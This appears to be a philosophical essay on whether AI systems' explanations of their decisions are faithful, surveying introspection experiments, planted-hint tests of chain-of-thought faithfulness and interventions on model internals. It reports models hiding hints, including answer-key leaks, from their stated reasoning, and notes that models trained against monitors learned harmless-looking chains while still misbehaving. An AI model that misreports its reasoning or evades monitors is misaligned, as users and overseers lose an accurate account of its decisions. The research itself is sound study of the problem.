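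Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices with theories that any observer could apply. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment. Students read a job application and rated the applicant on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. The researchers varied details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on an interviewer's desk, and compared groups of students to measure how much each detail affected the ratings. The students reported how much each detail had influenced them, and outsiders who had read only a short description of the situation guessed how much each would influence someone's ratings. For most of the ratings, the students' reports were close to the outsiders' guesses and had little relation to the actual effects. The students accurately reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders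 guessed this accurately too.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three of the fifteen trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. Participants noticed at the time in only 13% of these swaps, and in less than about a quarter even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Otherwise they defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising earrings that only the woman they had rejected was wearing, an effect known as choice blindness. In a later experiment, the researchers secretly reversed statements in a questionnaire on moral issues, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements as their own view.

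Critics replied that these experiments test for the wrong kind of knowledge. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the influence of position shows up only when you compare many shoppers, so no single shopper could have observed it. A shopper who said that her pair had the finer knit may also have been telling the truth about her motivating reason. The knit looked finer to her, perhaps because of the pair's position. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while working on a task than when asked for an explanation afterwards.

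The photographs raise another problem, because a person who misremembers which face she chose may still have known her reasons when she chose it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but had a trained interviewer first help some participants describe how they had chosen. Those participants detected the swap 80% of the time. People seem to have more access to their reasons than Nisbett and Wilson allowed, but they don't use it unless prompted, and they sound just as sure when they haven't used it.

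We therefore have to compare an explanation with what an informed outsider would have said. We can't judge it by how sincere or fluent it is, and checking its accuracy isn't enough, because the outsiders were also right about intelligence.

### Training an outsider to predict a model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made this comparison using language models. They asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of their reply would be if they were asked to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without a chain of thought.

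Before training, models did about as well on such questions as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the advantage didn't come from one model being more capable. More examples would probably not have closed the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's predictions of Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%.

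This is probably the best evidence against the predictive reading of the reduction claim, because the outsider had a long record of the system's behaviour and still did worse. But it only concerns a very small kind of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its reply internally and then extracts the property it was asked about. That would explain why models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, since they can't compose a whole review or story in one step. A model could also predict that it would write "Fuji" without knowing why it would not write "Everest".

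The advantage disappeared when the questions came closer to reasons. The researchers trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change an answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

Even the advantage on simple questions may not come from introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make them poor at predicting each other. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey describes later work which found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, with no extra benefit from predicting themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a similar result. For that paper, researchers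 trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3 8B, from a different developer, scored 70.3.

A twin who grew up with you might guess your reasons well because she resembles you. If resemblance also explains a system's advantage over an outsider, then closely related systems could state its reasons as well as it can. A forecaster who has only a record of its outputs would still be at a disadvantage, because she doesn't share the structure that these systems have in common.

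### Swapping one model's explanation for another's

Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary stated reasons by replacing a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Predictors from outside both families then guessed how the first model would answer a counterfactual question. If any sensible defence of the answer were enough, the substitute should have worked as well as the original.

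It came close. The table gives NSG, the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed, for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Outsider's explanation | Share of the gain that the outsider kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

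The systems' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The differences are small but too consistent to be due to chance. Without any explanation, the predictors got nearly three guesses in ten wrong, so an advantage of this size means roughly one more correct guess in every 100 to 200. The advantage was largest for breast cancer, at 4.6 points, and was only 0.9 points for the driving dilemmas.

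One example shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short service, while Claude's cited her low pay, junior position, age and education. The researchers then asked about an employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors forecast GPT-5.2's new answer correctly after reading its own explanation and incorrectly after reading Claude's.

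Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the outsider had almost no inputs and outputs to work from. The other model wrote the substitute explanation for its own answer, without having seen anything the first model had produced. This was like asking a second university's system why it had refused a similar student, and using the reply to explain Ana's refusal. If GPT-5.2 always gives a lot of weight to length of service, anyone who had read a few hundred of its past answers could learn that and include it in an explanation.

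The paper's additional experiments don't fill this gap, because none of them tested a rival fitted to the system's past outputs. Hiding the system's first answer only gives the predictor less information. Other experiments include all 18 models, with advantages of 0.8 to 4.4 points, or vary how much the models reason before answering. The largest advantage, 8.9 points, came when GPT-5.2 answered without a reasoning trace and Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the substitute, so the advantage probably doesn't come only from a model having seen its own trace.

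A fairer test would train an outside model on thousands of the system's answers, with the explanations removed, and ask it to explain new ones. The outside model would need the same record as the system. If the system's own explanations were still better, the predictive reading would be hard to defend. A university could try a rough version by giving another model the essay system's past decisions and Ana's refusal, then checking whether that model's explanation predicts Ben's and Chloe's results any worse than the system's own.

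### Reports of weights, probabilities and inner disturbances

A system could also show that it knows its reasons by reporting how much each consideration counts. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose as 100 different characters would. One character, Macbeth, chose between flats, and the researchers randomly set how much weight he gave to each of five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights behind them. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature, in conversations that contained no choices from which to infer the weights.

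The weights the models reported correlated with the weights in their actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For versions not trained on the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't simply guessing what most buyers want. After practice at reporting weights for other characters, their correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights the models used by having them make 50 new choices for each character and fitting a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to the results. They therefore checked the self-reports against a statistical model of outputs. The reports were moderately accurate, but a forecaster with the 50 choices could already work out the weights. The reports would be most useful to someone who had no such record.

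Lindsey's own experiments tested whether models could detect something that an outsider could not read in a transcript. He altered a model's internal activity while it was running, by adding a pattern that represents some concept, and asked whether it noticed anything. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this meets the condition of privileged access, because nothing in the input reveals the alteration. But they doubt that the models recognise it as an internal alteration. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported an internal alteration in these trials too, even after the researchers had explained the difference. Singh and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal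 quantity passes a threshold. Such a program could be reliable without representing its own states. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), argue that models can detect that something is wrong but can't identify which concept the researchers added.

An alarm of this kind gives a model privileged access in the strict sense, but that is much less than knowing why it refused a student. In other experiments, apparent self-knowledge rested on evidence that anyone could use. Models can sometimes report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains that these reports follow the style of the text. A model that has just written a "crazy" sentence on request will usually report a high temperature, whatever the real setting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),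 models are no better at predicting their own temperature than at predicting other models' temperatures.

Tests of grammatical judgement gave a similar result. Linguists have long relied on people's intuitions about whether a sentence is acceptable, so a language model might be expected to know which sentences it finds acceptable. Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgements of sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgements followed its own probabilities no better than they followed other models' probabilities. This is a demanding test, because models trained on much the same text will agree about most sentences, which leaves little for privileged access to add. Still, if a model could consult its own probabilities when asked, its judgements should have followed them at least slightly better.

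### Asking which change would have altered the answer

A student who asks why the system refused her often wants to know what she could have done differently. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tests whether models can answer that kind of question about their own decisions, by asking them to edit an input so that their decision changes. Among ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

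This doesn't show that large models know themselves better. The study had no outside model make the edits, and a good editor who changes "moving" to "tedious" in a film review will reverse almost any competent classifier's verdict. The study also warns against treating the edits as direct access to a model's reasoning.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did include outsiders. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the original names had evidently caused most of the mistakes. The researchers used thousands of such experiments to produce questions with known answers,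 of the form "If we changed this part of the prompt, would your behaviour change?"

Untrained models could do no better than chance at judging what had influenced their answers. In one test, a user described a personal quarrel and added an opinion about who was to blame, and the model agreed. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have given the same verdict without the user's opinion. In half the cases it would have. Qwen3 8B always said that removing the opinion would change its answer, and the far larger Qwen3.5 397B always said it would not, so each was right half the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations, did better than either model, with an accuracy of about 78% for Qwen3 8B and 65% for Qwen3.5 397B.

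Training raised the small model's score on this test to about 86%, but the improvement may not have come from privileged access. To check, Karvonen and colleagues repeated Binder's design with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on nearly 24,000 examples about itself, and trained the other model on the same examples. For both models, the outsider did as well on new cases as the model itself.

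The researchers aren't sure why an earlier study of planted hints, with the same two models, found an advantage for self-prediction. The effect may be fragile, or both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, in which case an advantage might have appeared with more data. The newest and broadest test of questions that resemble requests for reasons found no privileged access, at least in two small models. We don't have a comparable result for the largest current systems.

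### Whether privileged access would defeat the reduction claim

If better experiments established privileged access, the effect on the predictive reading would depend on what the forecaster is allowed to do. If she has a fixed record of, say, ten thousand past answers, and the system's reason still improves her forecasts, she has learned something from the reason that wasn't in the record. Binder's results suggest that this can happen, at least for trivial facts such as the second letter of a reply.

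But a forecaster with access to the system can usually ask it the new question and see what it does. Binder and Karvonen both acknowledge this about their own tests. If a model predicts itself by privately working out its answer, running the model gives an outsider the same information. Privileged access would then make prediction quicker, because one sentence from the system might save the forecaster fifty trials, but she would learn nothing about the system's behaviour that she couldn't learn from its outputs.

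Avoiding the need for trials matters most to people like Ana, who can't run them. If the university has updated the system since it refused her, nobody else may be able to run them either. A truthful report from the system could be her only source of information about that decision, though a better-placed observer could have found out the same thing.

The explanatory reading is more vulnerable. Ned Block's lookup machine could give the same answers as a system that thinks them through. If a system could truthfully report which of these it was doing, we would learn something that no number of further answers could settle. The experiments on self-prediction, weights and swapped explanations cannot show that a system can do this, because they all count a report as accurate when it agrees with the system's outputs. Lindsey's experiment is the right kind of test, because he knew what he had changed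 inside the model. But so far, the models have reliably reported little more than that something was unusual.

The other two readings don't depend on privileged access. A system with perfect knowledge of why it refused Ana would still have to express that reason in words she could interpret, and the reason might still be a bad one. A stated reason can also be true without privileged access. The students in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, even though strangers could have told them the same thing.

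## Testing whether the stated reason produced the answer

Suppose Ana's request was late and lacked a medical certificate, and the university's rules allow a refusal on either ground. The system cites only her lateness, but it may have refused her because of the certificate. The difference matters to Ana because she can still get a certificate but can't make her request any earlier. An outsider would probably cite lateness too, so comparing the system's account with an outsider's won't show what the refusal depended on.

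### Two good reasons and one "because"

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson used this kind of case to argue that reasons are causes. He took a person's reason for an action to be a want, or some other favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that the action is of that kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of someone who wants to watch her favourite television show, but turns on the set because she is lonely and wants company. Both wants make the action reasonable, so they would explain it equally well if that were all an explanation had to show. On Davidson's view, only her loneliness explains the action, because her wish to watch the show didn't cause it.

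Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by redescribing it or fitting it into a pattern. But if someone has two reasons for turning on the television, the action fits both patterns, even if only one was the reason they acted. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, reads Davidson's main argument as the claim that the causal view has no real alternative, which leaves open that somebody will find one. For testing an AI system, though, the causal view has the advantage that it suggests an experiment, which is to change one consideration while keeping the other and see whether the answer changes.

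Davidson also saw that a reason can cause an action in the wrong way. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they would have justified, but he didn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Speaks points out that it is difficult to say what causing an action "in the right way" means.

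The same thing could happen in a chain of thought. Suppose the essay system writes that Ana's late request is unfair to the others, and then refuses it. When a tester deletes that sentence, the system grants the request, so the sentence helped cause the refusal. But when the tester replaces it with a complaint about the weather, the system refuses again. The sentence about lateness had its effect through its gloomy tone, and its content made no difference. To rule this out, the tester must change what the sentence claims and check whether the answer changes to match.

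In epistemology, the basing relation is the link between a belief and the grounds on which someone holds it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues that we should look for a similar link between a model's explanations and its actions. In its experiments on compiler settings, language models often chose settings that worked but were wrong about why they worked. When the models adjusted the settings used to train other models, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. So even when a model succeeds and correctly explains why, its action may not have been based on that explanation.

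### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds an irrelevant detail to a question, then checks whether the model acknowledges that the detail influenced its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models defended their wrong answers in detail without mentioning the position. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, treats this as evidence against the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought.

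Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied a similar test to 12 models with openly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. For example, the model might read that the answer came from a Stanford professor, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times.

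Young then measured acknowledgement in several ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. In another, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models. A simpler keyword search compared the reasoning trace with the answer shown to users. Here are five of the models, with figures in per cent:

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4's judgement | Phrase search and three judges | Keywords in the trace | Keywords in the visible answer |
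|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

Qwen3.5-27B looks middling by the first method and almost perfect by the second. DeepSeek-R1's rate has also varied between studies. It was 39% for Chen and colleagues, 59% in a study by James Chua and Owain Evans that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% for Young, who suggests that his more explicit hints may partly explain the difference. These rates therefore depend on more than the model, and anyone who quotes one should also specify the hints and the judge.

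The kind of hint also made a large difference. Claude judged that models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints about unauthorised access, 53.9% of those from the professor, and 35.5% of those about their own earlier answer. Model size explained very little.

The average acknowledgement rate fell from about 87.5% in the traces to 28.6% in the visible answers. Young thinks this is because models suppress what they have recognised in their reasoning. That may be right, but the rate could also have fallen because visible answers are often brief and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Either way, Ana receives only the visible answer.

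When a hint changes an answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the chain has left out a cause, but the considerations it gives may still have affected the answer. A chain that mentions a planted hint may also be a poor guide to how the model answers ordinary questions. Most trials provide little evidence either way. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many didn't mention the cue in those cases. Leaving it out isn't clearly a fault, since a cue that had no effect may not belong in the explanation.

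### Why better models are harder to test with hints

The hint test can use only the answers that a hint changed, and hints change fewer of a better model's answers. If a model follows the hint on 2% of 500 questions, the tester has ten cases. If the model acknowledges the hint in five of them, its true rate of acknowledgement could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The ten cases are also unlikely to be typical, because they are the questions on which the model was easiest to sway. A model that ignores hints gives more reliable answers, but the test can't show whether its explanations are accurate.

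Anthropic has reported this problem in the system cards it publishes about new models. It wrote that Claude Opus 4 used the planted clues much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. In a later card, it wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", because its best earlier tests relied on misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw.

This went too far, because recent Claude models, including Fable 5, still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong than when it is correct. Correct hints make a worse test. If a model first gets a question wrong and then gets it right with a hint, it may have used the hint, or it may have solved the problem itself on the second attempt. If it solved the problem itself, it would be right not to mention the hint.

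Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now give outsiders only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, so if a hint is missing from the summary, an outside tester can't tell whether it was also missing from the original. The test still works on open models. In Young's study, hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

### Cutting and rewriting the chain of thought

A tester can also alter the chain of thought. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others.

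Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why the square root of 144 is 12. If we delete the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12. It may never have used the step, or it may have used it but also had another way to reach the answer, such as remembering it. Researchers have found that when they block one route through a network, another sometimes takes over. So a step could have produced the original answer even if deleting it makes no difference, just as a hired killer's shot can be fatal even if a second killer was waiting in case he missed.

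A changed answer is also ambiguous. The edited text may be so unlike the model's normal writing that the model behaves strangely, or the chain may matter only because it gives the model more steps in which to compute. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed. As with the complaint about the weather, the filler affected the answer even though its content was irrelevant.

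Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, combined this approach with hints. They applied two further tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test, using three small models. In the first, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, which changed fewer than 40% of the answers for most combinations of model and task. In the second, they trained the model to unlearn one step of its reasoning at a time, then asked for the answer without any chain of thought. For the smallest model, unlearning at least one of the steps changed the answer in half or more of the cases they could examine. The second test measures what the model has stored in its weights, so a model could pass it without having relied on the written chain.

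They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *x* be the original question and *c* the chain the model writes for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with the hint and the chain that the hint produces. Let *p*ₕ be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = average of [*p*ₕ(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*ₕ(*x*, *c*)],

indirect effect = average of [*p*ₕ(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*ₕ(*x*, *c*)].

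Suppose the hinted answer initially has a probability of 0.20. If the model reads the hint but keeps the chain it wrote without it, the probability rises to 0.45. If the model reads the question without the hint but is given the chain it wrote with it, the probability rises to 0.50. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect 0.30. Zaman and Srivastava found that, in every model and task, part of the professor's influence passed through chains that didn't mention him. When the hint was an answer hidden in the question's metadata, most of the effect was direct.

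So a chain of thought that omits the hint can still have helped produce the answer. An official whose boss wants a permit refused might look for a legal ground and find one, when he would have granted the permit if he hadn't. His stated ground contributed to the refusal, but an applicant who learns only the ground doesn't learn why the official was looking for one.

### Changing one fact in the question

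Nobody planted a hint in Ana's request, so a test of the refusal has to start from the facts in the request. Katie Matton and colleagues developed a method for this in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They used one language model to identify the concepts in a question and write realistic versions with one concept changed. They then estimated how much each concept affected the tested model's answers, and compared this with how often the model's explanations implied that the concept mattered. If the explanations are faithful, the two measures should rise and fall together. They found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and medical explanations that misreported which evidence had affected the answers.

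For Ana's request, the university could run each of four versions many times. Suppose the system refuses at these rates:

| | No certificate | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 95% | 15% |
| On time | 90% | 5% |

Adding a certificate lowers the refusal rate by 80 to 85 points, while making the request on time lowers it by 5 to 10, so a certificate would help Ana more. If nearly all the explanations cite lateness and none mentions the certificate, they are unfaithful, even though lateness does have a small effect.

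But suppose the system always refuses when either problem is present. Then correcting only one of them changes nothing, and a tester who changed one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing all four versions of the request would reveal the rule, but not which problem led the system to refuse Ana. One system might check the time first and stop if the request is late, while another might check for the certificate first and stop if it is missing. They would give the same verdict on every possible request, yet the first would have refused Ana for lateness and the second for the missing certificate. This is Davidson's problem again, and we can't solve it by changing the request.

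### Looking inside the network

Telling those two systems apart requires examining how they work. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its outputs. As Barez and colleagues describe the study, when the model added 36 and 59, some features acted like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others did calculations. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

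That explanation would justify the answer, because the school method does give 95, but the model hadn't used that method. We can't infer from this one example how often a model's account of a moral or legal decision is wrong in the same way. But the same kind of evidence could reveal such a mismatch even when the answer is correct and the explanation would justify it.

Other internal evidence is less conclusive. Zaman and Srivastava used a technique that translates a network's intermediate activity into words. When they applied it to chains of thought that never mentioned the Stanford professor, words from the hint appeared in the translated activity where the model wrote "answer", changed direction with a word like "however", or began a numbered step. This suggests that the hint was shaping the argument, but information can be present in a network without affecting the answer.

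Researchers can check whether the stated reason produced the answer by altering the system's internal activity and seeing what changes. But an alteration meant to remove one piece of information may disturb others. To test whether lateness produced Ana's refusal, researchers would also first have to decide which pattern of activity represents lateness, and they could get that wrong.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

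Barez and colleagues think such findings reveal a general problem. A network computes many things in parallel, so a single line of argument can describe at best part of what happens. In one case they cite, a model wrote that the longest side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct length, 13, without acknowledging the change. Following the written steps would not have led to its answer. Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful only if it is sound, causally relevant and reasonably complete, and they advise against relying on any chain as an explanation without further checks. They also estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models.

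Zaman and Srivastava reply that a chain can leave out a hint because it is incomplete, without misrepresenting what it does include. As evidence, they sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. With *n* chains that switched to the hinted answer, of which *m* mention the hint, this is

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the figure approached 90% with 16 chains. For the metadata hint, sampling more chains hardly helped.

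This is weak evidence that the individual chains were incomplete rather than false. If every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one in 16 would do so about 89% of the time, but 87% of chains would still omit him, and Ana has only one explanation. The distinction is still useful, because an incomplete explanation needs additions, while a false one needs replacing.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) gives a better reason for optimism. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how models use clues to answer questions they couldn't feasibly answer otherwise. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using it. This makes sense, because a model that can't do the necessary reasoning without writing it down has to include some of it in the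 chain.

This doesn't contradict Barez and colleagues, because a monitor can detect that a model used a clue even if the chain describes its use badly or leaves out other influences. METR's result is reassuring for someone watching a model for signs of a complicated plan, but it offers little comfort to a loan applicant who suspects that her race counted against her, because a model can be swayed by race without writing out several steps of reasoning. The result may also depend on how developers train their models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which developers rewarded models for chains that looked acceptable to a monitor, and the models learned to write harmless-looking chains while still misbehaving.

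### A machine that looks up every answer

The two essay systems check for different things first and give the same answers for different reasons. Ned Block's lookup machine is a more extreme case, since it gives a thinking person's answers but has no reasons. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used it to argue against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

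The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block supposes that a large team of programmers has listed every one in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. If the questioner chose from only 10,000 sentences on each of ten turns, the list would have to cover 10⁴⁰ conversations. Nobody will ever build such a machine, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle. He says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance.

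One objection is that this applies to every machine that people program. Block replies that an intelligent machine would have general methods of learning and solving problems, and could use them to think of things its makers hadn't. If the lookup machine makes a clever pun, by contrast, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block also denies that he is changing the meaning of "intelligent". He gives the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn how Jones found his brilliant moves, we no longer take them as evidence that he is brilliant. Block would accept Martians as intelligent even if their mental processes were quite different from ours, and he rules out only processes like the lookup machine's.

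An essay system of this kind could refuse Ana and explain that she was late. If she had been on time, it would have found a different entry, perhaps one that granted her request, so it would pass the test of changing one fact in the question. If the programmers had also listed what to print after every altered chain of thought, it would pass those tests too. A forecaster who knew the list could predict every verdict and every explanation. But the machine never weighed lateness against anything, and if anyone did, it was a programmer, before Ana wrote her request.

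Block's conclusion is about intelligence, and applying it to reasons takes a further step. Ana's late request led the machine to that entry, so lateness did cause the refusal. But the climber's wish to be rid of the weight also caused his grip to loosen, so anyone who accepts Davidson's point about causing an action in the right way can deny that the machine refused Ana for being late. The example alone won't persuade people who think the right pattern of responses is enough for having a reason. Even so, we can't tell from the record of outputs whether the university is using such a machine or a system that compares the time of the request with the deadline.

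### From forecasting outputs to forecasting interventions

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that we have given the forecaster too little to predict. She could also forecast what the system will do when someone deletes a sentence from its chain of thought or alters its internal activity. She could then distinguish the lookup machine from the system that compares times using predictions alone.

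These are different predictions from the ones she started with. Suppose two essay systems each refuse half of all requests, and each writes "late" in its chain of thought exactly when it is going to refuse. In the first system, the word leads to the refusal. The second system settles on its verdict before writing anything, and the word has no effect. A tester now inserts "late" into every chain. Writing do(late) for this intervention, we have

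P(refuse | late) = 1 for both systems,

P(refuse | do(late)) = 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

Nobody could work out the second line from a record of the systems' ordinary outputs, because the two records look the same.

In this case, the reductionist can rightly reply that a chain of thought is part of the model's input, so an edited chain is simply an unusual input. If the forecaster's record includes enough edited chains, she can learn what the edits do, and her model still forecasts outputs from inputs and past outputs. The experiments by Lanham and colleagues fit this description. So text-based tests of whether a stated reason produced an answer don't refute the reduction claim, although they require data that ordinary use wouldn't provide.

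Altering internal activity is different, because nobody can enter that change as an input. To predict its effects, the forecaster needs a model with variables for the system's internal states and how they affect one another. Block considers a similar move by behaviourists, who might describe a system by what it would output for each combination of input and internal state, rather than for each input alone. He suspects that many readers will think a genuine behaviourist could not concede this much. He is happy to accept the concession, since his machine still has the capacity to reply sensibly.

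A defender of the reduction claim who adds internal states concedes even more. A model that predicts what happens when we alter the state representing lateness is a causal model of the system rather than a statistical model of its outputs. It might tell us everything about why the system refused Ana, and anyone who had it would no longer need the system's explanation to find out. But that would establish a different claim, that stated reasons add nothing to a complete causal model. The explanatory reading was that a perfect forecaster of outputs already knows why the system produces them, and the two essay systems that check for different things first are enough to refute it.

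## Judging the reason as a justification and holding the system to it

If a complete causal model showed that lateness produced the refusal of Ana's request, she could accept this and still object that lateness was a poor ground for refusing her, because an extension would have harmed nobody. On the normative reading of the reduction claim, what a reason justifies is only a matter of what the system will output, so a good enough forecaster could settle that objection too. But a system that refuses 99% of late requests is only more predictable than one that refuses 60%, and doesn't have a better ground for refusing them. Dray thought historians must appraise an action to explain it, but Ana's objection requires an appraisal even when the explanation is complete.

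### Forecasts and intentions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". The first is a prediction, which needs evidence that it will happen, while the second expresses an intention, which needs a reason for acting. She also imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's notes.

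If the essay system writes "I don't grant late requests" and then grants Ben's, we can treat that sentence as an inaccurate description of its behaviour and correct it. We can also treat it as a standard the system should meet and ask whether it should have refused Ben. Someone who is only forecasting the system's behaviour would correct the sentence without asking whether the decision was right.

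AI developers face the same choice. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) describe a small Llama model that said it would not respond to requests involving cultural stereotypes or discrimination, then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Their training method rewards a model when its stated rules match its behaviour, and it can produce the match from either side:

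loss = λ · (behaviour loss) + (1 − λ) · (explanation loss).

Training changes only the stated rules when λ is 0 and only the behaviour when λ is 1. Training the stated rules raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour cut the failure rate on a standard test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%, without many more refusals of harmless ones.

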